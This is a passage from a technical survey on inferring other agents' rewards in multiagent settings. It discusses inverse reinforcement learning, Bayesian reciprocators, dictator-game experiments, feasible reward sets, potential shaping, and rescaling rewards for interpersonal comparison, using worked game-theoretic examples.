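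*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents a method that allows for teammates who do not know one another's rewards. An observer estimates what each agent could have come to believe about its teammate during the task.

The Observer starts with a list of reward profiles, such as "cares only about the task" or "cares only about helping". After each of an agent's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile. This gives a step-by-step record of what a watching teammate could reasonably have believed. The Observer then infers each agent's reward separately with single-agent IRL, while simulating the teammate according to the beliefs in that record. It adjusts the reward until the simulated agent performs actions such as searching rooms or moving victims roughly as often as the real agent did.

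The test was a simulated rescue mission with two agents. A Medic treated victims and could call for help, and an Explorer searched for victims and responded to calls. Evacuating a victim required both of them. Wu and colleagues generated 16 trajectories of 25 steps from known rewards and tried to recover those rewards under different assumptions about what the agents believed. The table gives the results for the Explorer.

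| Explorer's weight on | True reward | Beliefs fixed at the teammate's true profile | Beliefs inferred, true profile on the list | Beliefs inferred, true profile not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being near a teammate who calls for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The weight that best indicates the Explorer's concern for its teammate ranged from almost zero to more than twice its true value across the three sets of learned weights. All three sets still produced behavior close to the original. The average divergence between the learned and original choice probabilities was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 for an Explorer with the opposite goals. An Observer who saw only the behavior could therefore conclude that the Explorer cared mostly about helping, or that it hardly cared about helping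 at all.

When Wu and colleagues limited the list to a random profile, a task-only profile and a helping-only profile, the last two explained the Explorer's actions about equally well. When they had the method assume that each agent believed its teammate's goals were the opposite of what they really were, the inferred weights never converged. They conclude that the choice of profiles matters most.

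Wu and colleagues also ran the task with agents that did not know each other's rewards at first and learned about them during the task. The method again reproduced the behavior closely. All of these agents were simulated, and each chose its actions using the kind of planning the method assumes.

### Caring about others according to their type

Wu and colleagues' Observer watches from outside, but a player has to act on what it infers. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that does both, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It competes with a Selfish type, which counts only its own payoff, and an Altruistic type, which counts everybody's payoff as much as its own. For two players, the Reciprocator's objective is

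U₁ = r₁ + B × r₂

where B is player 1's belief, between 0 and 1, that player 2 is a Reciprocator too. The altruism weight is now the result of an inference. It is near 1 for a partner that player 1 recognizes as its own kind and near 0 for anyone else.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has the same payoffs as the donation game, but in which the players take turns to give or keep. As with λ, player 1 gives when B is above 1/3. Its prior is 50% that player 2 is a Reciprocator, with the rest split equally between the other types, so it starts by giving. The next table shows how one choice by player 2 changes player 1's beliefs if every player does what it intends 95% of the time.

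| What happened | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish | Player 1's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 moves first and gives | 66% | 33% | 2% | Give |
| Player 2 moves first and keeps | 9% | 5% | 86% | Keep |
| Player 1 kept, then player 2 gives | 9% | 86% | 5% | Keep |
| Player 1 kept, then player 2 keeps | 66% | 2% | 33% | Give |

Keeping is strong evidence of selfishness when player 2 moves first, but not when player 1 has just kept. After player 1 keeps, even a Reciprocator in player 2's position would think it only 9% likely that player 1 is also a Reciprocator, and would keep as well. Player 1 can make this distinction only because it considers what player 2 believes. This also lets the players recover from mistakes. If player 1 keeps by mistake and player 2 keeps in response, player 1 still thinks it 66% likely that player 2 is a Reciprocator, so it gives on its next turn.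 The gift brings player 2's belief that player 1 is a Reciprocator back up from 9% to 50%, and player 2 starts giving again.

The behavior in the third row is less attractive. If player 2 gives even after player 1 has kept, player 1 concludes that player 2 is probably an unconditional altruist and stops giving, so it treats the most generous kind of partner like a selfish one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept this and call the Reciprocator a parochial cooperator because it values only the welfare of those it recognizes as its own type.

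To compute the table, player 1 needs to know what player 2 believes about player 1, which brings back the regress. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object to cutting the regress off at a fixed depth because this leads to unstable beliefs and the number of nested models grows exponentially. They use common knowledge instead. Player 1 assumes that player 2 believes whatever an outsider would conclude from the events that both players saw. Player 2 makes the same assumption about player 1, so one shared set of beliefs replaces the hierarchy. Each group of players that has seen the same events needs its own set. The number of sets grows in proportion to the number of players if all interactions are private or all are public. If different players see different events, it can reach 2ᴺ for N players, or about a million for twenty.

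Most classic strategies for repeated games choose between two labeled actions by a fixed rule, such as copying the partner's last choice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted an agent that could also handle unfamiliar situations, so they built a generator that never produces the same decision twice. Each decision involves two or three players. One of them either does nothing or picks one of a random number of possible transfers, each with its own cost to the giver and benefit to the receiver. The actions have no labels, so a player can only judge them by their payoffs.

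They then let the types compete in simulated evolution. In populations of ten, players repeatedly copied the type of another player, favoring those with high payoffs, and occasionally switched to a random type. The results were as follows:

- When pairs met repeatedly in private, with an error rate of 2.5%, the Reciprocator became the most common type once each pair played at least three rounds. In shorter games, the Selfish type won.
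- With nine rounds, the Reciprocator outcompeted the Selfish type as long as players made errors less than 30% of the time.
- When no pair met more than once but everybody could watch, reputation was enough to sustain cooperation, even with an error rate above 20%.
- Errors in what players saw did more damage. If players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions, the Selfish type took over.

The last result follows from the shortcut for beliefs. Players assume they have seen the same things even when they haven't, so their models of one another are inaccurate.

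Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested the Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, several more forgiving rules, extortion strategies, and unconditional cooperation and defection. The Reciprocator was the most common strategy at nearly all the combinations of error rate, game length and benefit they tried. The cooperative rules broke down completely at error rates above 10%, while the Reciprocator remained the most common at two to three times that rate. It weighs the whole history instead of only the last move or two, as a fixed rule does, so one bad move from a trusted partner changes its belief very little.

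Some of this advantage comes from the Reciprocator's prior, which covers exactly the types of player in the tournament. The Selfish type maximizes its payoff in the current round and never gives now in order to receive later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behavior without adopting its objective, but these simulations do not test that claim against a selfish player that plans ahead.

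The Reciprocator also never has to infer what a gift is worth to its partner, because it sees every player's payoffs and the generator ensures that the receiver gains more from every transfer than the giver loses. In the transfusion example, the Reciprocator can find out whether player 2 would give blood for player 1's sake, but it already knows whether the blood would help player 2.

### What people infer about each other

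Designers can build Bayes' rule into simulated agents. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied whether people update their beliefs in a similar way. They used dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two ways to divide points between itself and a recipient, who has no say. Other participants observed some choices and predicted later ones. These predictions are better evidence of the predictors' beliefs than their own choices would be, because their choices would also reflect their generosity.

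In the first experiment, 83 students each made 160 predictions about four computer-controlled characters. One maximized the total payoff, one maximized its own, one tried to get ahead of the recipient, and one reduced its own payoff. A single choice rarely identified a character, since several often preferred the same option. Stanley and colleagues' model starts with a prior over how much a chooser values its own payoff and the recipient's, and updates it after each observed choice. The researchers scored the model by the negative log-likelihood of the participants' predictions, where a lower score means a better fit.

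| Model of the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Updates beliefs over a fine grid of preferences | 5,811 |
| Has preferences in its prior but never learns | 10,684 |
| Uses only the last choice | 12,058 |
| Sorts choosers into good and evil | 14,640 |
| Sorts choosers into standard types such as altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 |
| Knows the four real types and how common each one is | 17,381 |

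Every model in the table except the first did worse than giving each option a probability of 50% throughout, which would score about 9,200 on this many predictions. The last three models also used fixed priors, which Stanley and colleagues did not fit to the participants. A stronger comparison came from a search through more than 15,000 models with three to six types each and fitted priors. The best of these scored about 8,470. The winning model gave the participants' actual predictions a typical probability of about 65%, against 53% for the best model with a few types. People seem to place others on a scale of generosity instead of sorting them into a few kinds, at least when they see many choices by the same four characters.

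How quickly such a model learns depends strongly on its prior. Across 945 simulated pairs, the correlation between the choosers' inferred and true altruism was about 0.30 after 23 rounds. It was between 0.79 and 0.91 for predictors with the broadest priors, but negative for those with the narrowest, because their initial estimates hardly changed.

In the second experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight, alternating between choosing and predicting, with payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5. Stanley and colleagues used these data to compare 476 formulas for how a chooser values an outcome. To keep the computation manageable, they did this with a version of the model that did not update its beliefs. The best formula for the value of option A over option B was

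U(A) = s(x_A − x_B)^γ₁ + a(y_A − y_B)^γ₂ − e × max(y_A − x_A, 0)^γ₃ − g × max(x_A − y_A, 0)^γ₃

where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the recipient's. The parameter s measures self-interest, a altruism, e envy (a dislike of having less than the other) and g guilt (a dislike of having more). The exponents let large differences count for more or less than in proportion to their size.

The ranking used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a formula for each extra parameter. The best formula led the next one by 17, where a difference of 10 is conventionally decisive. Removing altruism worsened the score by about 442, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by about 233. An Observer who uses only the altruism weight λ would therefore misread some of these choosers. Someone who gives up points to avoid being ahead would look altruistic, even if they did not care how well the recipient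 did.

The last table compares the choosers' average parameters with what predictors expected before they had seen any choices.

| | Choosers | Predictors' initial expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

On average, predictors expected a larger share of altruism than choosers showed, although Stanley and colleagues write the opposite, that predictors slightly overestimated how far self-interest dominates altruism. Predictors also expected people to resent being behind and not to mind being ahead, but choosers on average disliked being ahead and hardly minded being behind. Participants' own altruism as choosers was almost unrelated to the altruism they expected from others (correlation 0.03).

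It is harder to tell how common spite was. The paper's introduction reports negative altruism in about 27% of participants, and its results section reports it in 51% of choosers. The paper also gives two figures for how much more people valued their own payoff than the other person's, about three times and about nine times. The participants were students who received course credit and played for points, so they might choose differently at higher stakes. They also knew they might meet the same people again, and Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent spite may have been punishment for an earlier choice.

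## What does behavior leave undetermined about a reward?

In Stanley and colleagues' simulations, predictors with broad priors estimated the choosers' altruism well after 23 rounds. Their model described each chooser by a few parameters, all of which influenced its choices. A reward function can also have parts that don't influence what the agent does, and an Observer can't learn anything about those parts however long it watches.

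The *feasible reward set* contains every reward that fits the observed behavior, given the Observer's assumptions about how rewards lead to behavior. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies this set for players in a Nash equilibrium. For an Observer that wants to help, a large feasible set is a problem only when two rewards in it imply different answers about which of the Observer's own actions would be better for the observed agent.

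### Rewards that fit almost any behavior

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that payoffs of zero everywhere are compatible with any equilibrium. An Observer that settled on this reward would never give up any of its own reward to help, whatever its altruism weight. It would miss opportunities to help, but it would have no reason to interfere.

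Assuming noisy choice with a known, positive β rules out the zero reward. An agent that gets nothing from any action would then choose at random, and a player 2 that gives in 27% of its games is not choosing at random. Noise also reveals how an agent ranks the options it likes less. Someone who always orders tea reveals that they like tea best, but not whether they prefer coffee or water. If they occasionally order coffee and hardly ever order water, we can infer that they prefer coffee to water. Skalse and Abate point out more generally that two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently.

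Some feasible rewards are more harmful than a reward of zero because they misrepresent the game. Suppose two players always hunt stag together. Under the Nash assumption, this implies only that neither would gain by hunting hare while the other hunts stag. Freihaut and Ramponi show that each player's rewards when the other hunts hare could be anything. In one of their examples, hunting stag is best whatever the other player does. Another example has additional equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. A player who believed the first example would expect its partner to keep hunting stag even if the player switched to hare, although in a real stag hunt the partner would do better to switch too.

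Freihaut and Ramponi suggest accepting only rewards that fit all of the original game's equilibria. They acknowledge that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. An Observer who has seen only one equilibrium also has no record of the others.

The Nash assumption also causes difficulty when actions are rare. In an exact equilibrium, a player who sometimes takes each of two actions must value them equally. If player 2 never gives, every reward that makes giving no better than keeping is feasible, but if it gives even once in a million rounds, only rewards that make the two equal are feasible. Barbara and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the feasible set in such cases, because no fixed number of rounds can rule out a sufficiently rare action.

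The Observer can solve the problem if it knows a minimum probability for every action that a player uses. With a minimum of 1%, about 300 rounds give a 95% chance of seeing such an action at least once. Estimating the frequencies to within a tolerance of ε then takes further rounds, whose number grows as 1/ε². Barbara and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which players may miss gains of up to α. The feasible set is then learnable, but learning it requires more data as α gets smaller.

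### When shaping stops cancelling

*Potential shaping* changes a reward without changing what an agent should do. It starts from a function Φ that attaches a number to each state. In the form given by Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

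At each step, R′ adds to R the discounted value of Φ at the state the agent enters and subtracts the value of Φ at the state it leaves. Each subtracted term cancels the term added on the previous step, so in the long run only −Φ(starting state) is left. Every policy's return changes by this same amount. An Observer that wants to help therefore loses nothing by recovering R′ instead of R, because whichever course of events is better for the agent under one is also better under the other.

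In a game, this holds only if the Observer attributes the changes to the right player. Suppose that in the repeated donation game with γ = 0.9, player 1 has always copied player 2's previous choice. Let Φ be 10 just after player 1 has given and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 9 to player 2's reward in each round when player 1 gives and subtracts 10 in the next round. Because 10 points a round later are worth 9 now, the two changes cancel whatever either player does.

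An Observer who treats player 1 as part of the environment writes player 2's reward in terms of the state and player 2's own action. It therefore has to attach the 9 points to player 2 having given in the previous round, which has always preceded player 1's gift, instead of to the gift itself. The recovered reward then adds 9 whenever player 2 gave in the previous round and subtracts 10 whenever player 1 did. As long as player 1 keeps copying, the changes still cancel.

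If player 1 acts on what it learned and starts giving in every round, the inferred reward becomes wrong. The loss of 10 still follows every gift, but the 9 points come only when player 2 has given too. Player 1 would calculate that each of its gifts takes nine points from player 2, when in fact each adds three. It would also expect player 2 to keep giving to get the 9 points.

Freihaut and Ramponi's formula for the rewards of noisy players contains this kind of averaged shaping. For a single agent, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. That average depends on how likely each result is, which for player 2 depends on player 1's policy. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate show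 that even a tiny error in these probabilities can lead to a very different reward. The problem can therefore arise even when a helper changes its policy only slightly.

### What a fixed partner reveals

The L and R game showed that a player's choices reveal its reward only as an average over what its partner does. This matters more to an Observer that wants to help. Suppose player 2 decides each morning whether to work in the library or the café, without knowing where player 1 will be. Player 1 spends half its days in each place. The table gives two possible rewards for player 2.

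| Where player 2 works | Reward if it wants company | Reward if it wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Library, with player 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Library, without player 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Café, with player 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Café, without player 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under both hypotheses, the library is worth 1.5 on average and the café 0.5, so with β = 1, player 2 goes to the library on 73% of days. Player 1 can't learn which reward is correct from this frequency, however many days it records.

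The two rewards require opposite kinds of help. If player 2 wants company, player 1 should always go to the library, where player 2 will join it 95% of the time and get an average reward of 2.86. A player 2 that wants quiet would then mostly go to the café and average only 0.73. If player 1 always goes to the café instead, player 2 averages 2.86 if it wants quiet and 0.73 if it wants company.

Freihaut and Ramponi find the same limit in Markov games, where single-agent theory can recover only the reward averaged over the other player's actions.

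### Changing one's own behavior to learn more

Player 1 can find out whether player 2 wants company or quiet by going to the library every day for a while. Player 2 will then be there 95% of the time if it wants company, but only 27% of the time if it wants quiet. If player 1 initially considers the two equally likely, finding player 2 in the library on the first day raises the probability that player 2 wants company to 78%.

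Bergerault and colleagues study such probing in games like the one between the ranger and the poacher, where a follower responds noisily to the policy that a leader commits to. Their goal is *strategic identifiability*, which means that the follower's behavior contains enough information for the leader to plan well with the inferred reward. If the leader uses only one policy, then in the worst case it has at most a 50% chance of keeping its loss relative to planning with the true reward below a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

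Their algorithm chooses its policies in order to learn. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and works as follows:

- In a warm-up phase, the leader uses a mix of actions, planned in advance, that covers the features as evenly as possible.
- After each response, it finds the weights that make all the responses so far most probable.
- It then commits to the policy whose response should reduce its remaining uncertainty most, observes one response, and repeats.

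After K such rounds, the leader's loss is of order d/√K with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order √(d/K) in the hardest games, so the algorithm's dependence on K is essentially the best possible. However, the guarantee requires a long warm-up, whose length grows exponentially with how strongly the follower's preferences determine its choices.

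In a simulated contest between a ranger and a poacher, the algorithm did about as well as or better than every alternative, averaged over 50 runs. Some alternatives had the advantage of learning from players already in equilibrium. The alternatives also included choosing policies at random and choosing one at random and keeping it.

This helps the ranger, but the loss that shrinks with K is measured in the ranger's own payoff, so we can't tell from a small loss which patrols the poacher would like best.

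### The part of a reward that no response reveals

In the library example, player 1's presence changed which option was better for player 2. In the one-shot donation game, player 1's gift makes player 2 better off but doesn't change which option is better. The formula for noisy choice shows that no probe can then reveal what the gift is worth to player 2.

Let π₁(a₁) be the probability that player 1 takes action a₁, and let r₂(a₁, a₂) be player 2's reward when it takes action a₂. The average reward of a₂ is

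V(a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁) r₂(a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over player 1's actions. Player 2 takes a₂ with probability

P(a₂) = exp(βV(a₂)) / Σ exp(βV(a₂′)),

where the sum runs over all of player 2's actions a₂′.

Adding to player 2's reward any function k(a₁) that depends only on player 1's action changes every V(a₂) by the same amount, K = Σ π₁(a₁) k(a₁), which does not depend on a₂. This multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(βK), so the probability stays the same. A different policy for player 1 would give a different K, but that would cancel too. The conclusion also holds for a perfectly rational player 2, whose choice depends only on the differences between the values of its actions, because adding K to every value leaves those differences unchanged.

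This is why, in the donation game, player 2 behaves the same whether a gift from player 1 is worth 3 or −3 to it. To change the reward from the first to the second, we add k = −6 when player 1 gives and k = 0 when player 1 keeps. Player 2 still does better by 1 if it keeps than if it gives, however often player 1 gives.

Game theorists identified this part of a payoff for other reasons. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) showed how to split any finite game into three parts. The potential part represents what players have in common, the harmonic part represents conflict between them, and the nonstrategic part has no effect on anyone's choices. In a game with only the nonstrategic part, each player's payoff depends only on the other players' actions (*Decomposition of games*, 2019).

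Candogan and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose between two activities, O and F. Both want to choose the same activity, but they prefer different ones. Adding 1 to the first player's payoff whenever the second chooses O leaves both equilibria unchanged, although the first player is now better off in the one where both choose O.

We find the *non-strategic component* of player 2's payoff by averaging that payoff over player 2's own actions while holding player 1's action fixed. The donation game splits as follows.

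| | Player 2's payoff | Non-strategic component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gives, player 2 gives | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Player 1 gives, player 2 keeps | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 keeps, player 2 gives | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player 1 keeps, player 2 keeps | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The remainder contains only player 2's preference for keeping, worth 1 point. The non-strategic component contains the entire benefit of receiving a gift and everything that makes the game a social dilemma, since the remainder gives player 2 no reason to care what player 1 does.

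Candogan and colleagues prove that the non-strategic component does not affect a game's equilibria but fundamentally affects how good those equilibria are for the players. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome makes somebody better off without making anybody worse off. By changing only the non-strategic component, they can turn a game into one whose equilibria are exactly its Pareto optimal outcomes. In the donation game, both players would prefer mutual giving to mutual keeping when gifts are worth 3. If gifts are instead worth −3, mutual giving would leave both players with −4, and mutual keeping is the best outcome for each. The players behave the same way in both cases, so an Observer cannot tell from their behavior whether a society is failing to cooperate or its members are right to leave each other alone.

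Freihaut and Ramponi analyze a stag hunt, a game with richer interactions, that shows the same limit. The Observer knows that the two players have symmetric rewards, how noisy each one is, and that they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Because the players' partners hunt stag at different rates, the Observer gets two different averages of the same rewards. From these, it can work out that stag is better than hare by 3 if the partner hunts stag, and that hare is better than stag by 1 if the partner hunts hare. But Freihaut and Ramponi note that the individual rewards remain undetermined. The Observer therefore can't tell how much a hare hunter would gain or lose if its partner switched to stag.

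They then look for conditions under which the rewards can be identified. One is that each player's reward is the sum of a term for its own action and a term for the other's. The donation game already meets this condition, but the term for the other's action remains unknown. Their positive result also requires the game to be zero-sum, so that player 1's own choices reveal how its actions affect player 2. If player 1 gains 1 by an action, player 2 must lose 1. This result can't help player 1 find actions that benefit both players, because a zero-sum game has none.

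### How an Observer could learn what a gift is worth

Player 1 can learn about the missing component if player 2 can influence whether it receives gifts. In the repeated game, player 1 could commit to copying player 2's last choice, which makes giving worth 0.9b − 1 more to player 2 than keeping. With β = 1, a player 2 that considers only its own payoff still gives 85% of the time if b is 3, but only 27% if b is 0 and 2% if b is −3. Player 1 can now easily distinguish hypotheses that previously looked identical, because player 2's choice affects whether it receives a gift.

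Other efforts can serve the same purpose. If player 2 walks an hour to a clinic where player 1 gives blood, it probably expects to benefit, whereas if it pays to be left off the list of recipients, it probably does not. The size of the effort sets a lower limit on how much player 2 thinks is at stake. A lack of effort tells us less, since player 2 may have no way to influence player 1.

Alternatively, player 1 can infer b from outcomes by assuming that player 2 values them equally whoever brings them about. Suppose player 2 can buy an iron supplement that costs it 1 point and raises its blood count by 1 unit. If it buys the supplement half the time, the noisy model implies that a unit is worth 1 point to it. If player 1 also sees that a transfusion raises the count by 3 units, it can infer that b is 3. If the transfusion lowers the count by 3 units, b is −3.

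In Bergerault and colleagues' setting, the choice of features determines whether such an inference is possible. A follower's responses give information about a feature's weight only if the follower's own action affects that feature. Player 2 can affect "Player 2's blood count" by buying a supplement but can't affect "Player 1 gave", so the weight of the second feature stays unknown under every policy that player 1 could try in the one-shot game.

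The inference therefore depends heavily on an assumption about features, which the Observer may be unable to test. The calculation above assumes that three units are worth three times as much as one and that their source is irrelevant. A patient who refuses transfusions on religious grounds may buy the same supplement just as often. Player 1 would then infer a benefit of 3 from accurate observations and do something the patient considers seriously wrong.

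### Mistakes about how rational an agent is

All of this assumes that the Observer knows how player 2 turns its preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behavior as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that selects actions based on the reward, and prove that observing behavior is not enough to separate the two.

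In the 100 donation games from earlier, an Observer who assumed that β was 1 concluded that player 2 preferred keeping by about 1. But if β is −1, so that player 2 tends to choose the option it likes less, the same 27 gifts imply that it prefers *giving* by about 1. A planner that gives 27% of the time out of habit alone would also fit the same behavior, with a reward of zero.

A planner that reverses every preference, combined with the reversed reward, makes the same predictions in every situation as the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, unlike with more familiar ambiguities, observing the agent in however many environments cannot resolve this one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds hardly any complexity, and they argue that a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true combination from others that would lead to very bad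 decisions. They conclude that the Observer needs normative assumptions, which it cannot derive from observations alone. One such assumption would be that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random.

The argument that simplicity is not enough to infer preferences from behavior is open to challenge, because it might also work against most of science. Physicists explain what they observe by combining laws with starting conditions. Many combinations fit, including absurd ones, yet choosing simple theories seems to serve physicists well. A defender can answer that the two cases differ, because the simplest theory that predicts human behavior may describe something like neurons and not mention preferences at all. The simplest planner and reward that reproduce that theory's predictions could then be an artificial pair, such as a planner that specifies all the behavior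 and a reward that adds no information.

A complete reversal of preferences is not a serious worry in practice, and one mild assumption excludes it. Ordinary biases are harder to deal with. Suppose keeping is the default in the donation game, and player 2 accepts the default without thinking in half of the 100 games. Its other 50 choices were deliberate, and it gave in 27 and kept in 23. The same record then implies that player 2 slightly prefers giving, by ln(27/23), or 0.16. An Observer who assumes that all 100 choices were deliberate gets the sign of player 2's preference wrong, although that assumption is also plausible.

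Only some of these errors produce the large mistakes that Skalse and Abate warn of. An Observer that assumes the wrong positive β gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks player 2's policies correctly. An error in the discount factor can be much worse. A gain of 900 followed one round later by a loss of 1,000 is worth 0 to an agent with γ = 0.9, but −50 to an agent with γ = 0.95. Potential shaping can involve numbers of any size, so even a tiny error in γ can leave the Observer with a reward that ranks policies very differently from the true one.

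Skalse and Abate also show that no behavioral model in which policies change continuously with rewards, including the noisy one, is robust to small errors in the observed policy. For example, a player 2 that gives 49.9% of the time prefers keeping, and one that gives 50.1% of the time prefers giving, but an Observer would need an enormous number of rounds to tell them apart. Their measure of error treats these two players as complete opposites because it ignores how strong the preferences are overall. But confusing the players in this example would matter very little for a helper, because each preference is worth only about 0.004 points.

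Their theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering fewer rewards may avoid some of the problems, provided that the true reward is still among them. They also suggest using weaker measures of error and combining behavior with other sources of information, but they still regard the results as a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want.

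An Observer can also assume a limit on how much reward player 2 loses through mistakes, instead of modeling those mistakes precisely. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each person observed, the Observer sets the most reward that person could be losing compared with ideal behavior, then keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

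Suppose player 2 gives 27% of the time and loses at most 0.3 points per round through its mistakes. If it prefers keeping by D, it loses an average of 0.27 × D per round by giving, so D is at most 1.11. If it prefers giving by D, it loses an average of 0.73 × D per round by keeping, so D is at most 0.41. If another player with the same preferences gives 5% of the time and loses at most 0.1 points per round through its mistakes, then both can prefer giving by at most 0.11. This narrows the range without any assumption about defaults or noise.

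Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set never grows as people are added, and that observing enough suitably varied people can identify the rewards for which the ideal behavior is optimal, even if none of them behaves ideally. They also construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on noisy choice and one on ranking the people by skill, remain wrong by a fixed amount while their own error bound becomes arbitrarily small. The approach requires everyone observed to share one reward, which co-players in a game often do not. It can also exclude the true reward if a limit is too strict.

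Even then, a constant reward remains feasible, because no choice can lose anything if all choices are worth the same. Kim and colleagues need additional criteria to choose among the remaining rewards. In the one-shot donation game, no limit on player 2's mistakes would narrow down b, because nothing player 2 does affects whether it receives a gift from player 1.

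## How does an agent weigh an inferred reward against its own?

Suppose player 1 has to choose between two options. Option A gives player 1 a reward of 4 and player 2 a reward of 1, while option B gives each of them 3. With an altruism weight of 1, player 1 compares 4 + 1 with 3 + 3 and picks B. But player 1 has only inferred player 2's rewards, so its estimates may be k times the true values. It then compares 4 + k with 3 + 3k and picks B only if k is more than 1/2.

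Player 1 can't work out k from player 2's behavior because, as in the 100 donation games, the behavior reveals only the product of β and the difference in reward. Suppose player 1 has watched player 2 choose between these two outcomes for itself, and player 2 took the better one 88% of the time, which makes the product about 2. If player 1 assumes β is 1, it infers a difference of 2 and picks B. If it assumes β is 5, it infers a difference of only 0.4, which is too little to make up for the point it loses by picking B, so it picks A. Watching player 2 in other situations doesn't help, because β multiplies the differences in reward there too.

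A wrong scale k has the same effect as a different altruism weight λ, because player 1's decision depends only on their product. A kind player 1 behaves selfishly if k is too small and makes big sacrifices for trivial benefits if k is too large.

Adding a constant to player 2's reward doesn't affect the choice here, since it raises both options equally. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparing utility levels (whether one person is as well off as another) from comparing utility differences (whether one person gains as much as another loses). An agent that adds up rewards only has to compare differences, but an agent that favors whoever is worse off has to compare levels too, so it also needs a common zero point.

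### Putting two rewards on one scale

Many economists have doubted that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Jevons wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* that he saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in two minds, a remark that Narens and Luce (1983) quote as typical of the argument. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) explains that the numbers representing one person's preferences have an arbitrary unit, so we can't tell from those numbers alone that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

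An Observer that has to act anyway needs an assumption to fix the unit. If it uses the same β for everybody, it gives careful choosers more weight than careless ones. Suppose two patients would each gain 3 from a transfusion, and one chooses with β = 2 and the other, who is distracted, with β = 0.5. An Observer that assumes β = 1 for both infers benefits of 6 and 1.5.

Another common fix is to give both agents' rewards an *equal norm*. If each reward is a weighted sum of features, the Observer rescales one set of weights so that the absolute values in each set add up to the same total. This assumes everyone cares equally strongly overall, so someone who cares about many things gets less weight on each. It also ignores how often each feature occurs, and any weight the Observer wrongly infers takes up part of the total.

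*Equal range* rescales rewards so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same for both agents. The result depends on which outcomes the Observer includes. The table shows the choice between A and B, with and without a third option, when player 1 rescales player 2's rewards to match its own range.

| Third option | Player 1's range | Player 2's range | Multiplier for player 2's rewards | Better of A and B |
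|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Gives both players 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | B |
| Gives player 1 2 and player 2 −9 | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | A |

When there are only two options and the players disagree, the rule always produces a tie because it makes their preferences equally strong. In the last row, an option that is worst for both players changes the decision. *Equal variance*, which gives the rewards the same spread around their averages, has the same problem, with multipliers of 1.36 and 0.16 in the last two rows.

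MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of rescaling narrow because it covers one decision at a time. They show that any narrow method can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to rescale over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely each one was at the start. A single decision can then matter much more to one party than to another. But they acknowledge that we often have little idea where an option falls in such a wide range.

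They mainly discuss how to weigh moral theories against one another, but they consider the arguments relevant to comparisons between people too. They judge each method by whether it gives everyone an "equal say", and tentatively conclude that equal variance does this best. Suppose one person rates 50 outcomes at 1 and 50 at 0, while another rates 98 outcomes at 0.5, one at 1 and one at 0. Both have a range of 1, so under equal range the first person's preference for any outcome rated 1 over any rated 0 counts as much as the second person's preference for their single best outcome over their single worst. Equal variance multiplies the second person's ratings by about seven relative to the first person's.

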